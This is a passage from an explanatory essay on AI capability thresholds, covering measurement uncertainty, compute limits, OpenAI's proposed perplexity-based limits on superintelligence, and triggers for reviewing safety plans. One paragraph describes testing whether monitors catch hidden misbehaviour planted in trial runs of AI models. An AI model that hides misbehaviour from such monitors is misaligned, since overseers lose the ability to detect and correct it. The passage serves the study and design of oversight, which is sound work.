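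It can also be hard to measure whether a company has crossed a specific threshold, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's twofold threshold showed. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. A numerical threshold can't serve as a warning if the uncertainty in the measurement extends well to either side of it.

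### One broad threshold

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for an international authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Computing power is fairly easy to observe, but Sarma and colleagues call it a crude measure, because the same amount can produce very different abilities and developers can design their systems to stay just below a limit.

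In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. It set out a series of capability thresholds, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

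OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p(next token | preceding tokens))

If a model always gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Pretraining already minimises the average loss from which perplexity is calculated, so measuring it takes little extra work. The measure covers every subject in the text, so nobody has to choose a list of jobs or dangers to test. To compare models fairly, testers would need private text that no company had trained on, and would have to adjust for the different ways companies divide text into tokens.

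But no point on the scale corresponds to "human level". People are poor at guessing the exact next word, and models became better at it than people long before those models could do most jobs. A limit relative to human ability would therefore depend on the other tests, and the problem of choosing tasks would return. A system that learns mainly by acting in the world, the kind Sutton wants to build, might also predict text badly and still be very capable.

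Perplexity could also fail to reflect the most important change if a missing ability is holding AI back. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, even though its ability to predict text was the same with each one. A system that gained lasting memory through its software could become far more useful while its perplexity on a fixed set of documents stayed the same. Any rule based on perplexity would therefore need to require new tests after a major change to a model's memory or tools, as well as after a new training run.

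The most useful part of the proposal may be its condition for passing the first threshold. OpenAI thinks passing should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and testers can investigate that without deciding whether a model is AGI. For instance, they could plant hidden misbehaviour in trial runs and count how often the monitors catch it. A company would then have to stop and check when a broad measure reached the threshold, and a specific test would determine whether it could continue.

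Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. Until someone sets the first limit, a company could agree to the principle and still decide for itself that it hadn't reached that limit.

Some decisions can wait longer for evidence than others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust jobs policy as they observe effects on employment, but that safety measures have to respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can cause harm before many people use it. They propose reviewing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A government could adopt either trigger today and have someone outside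 the AI companies measure whether it has been met.
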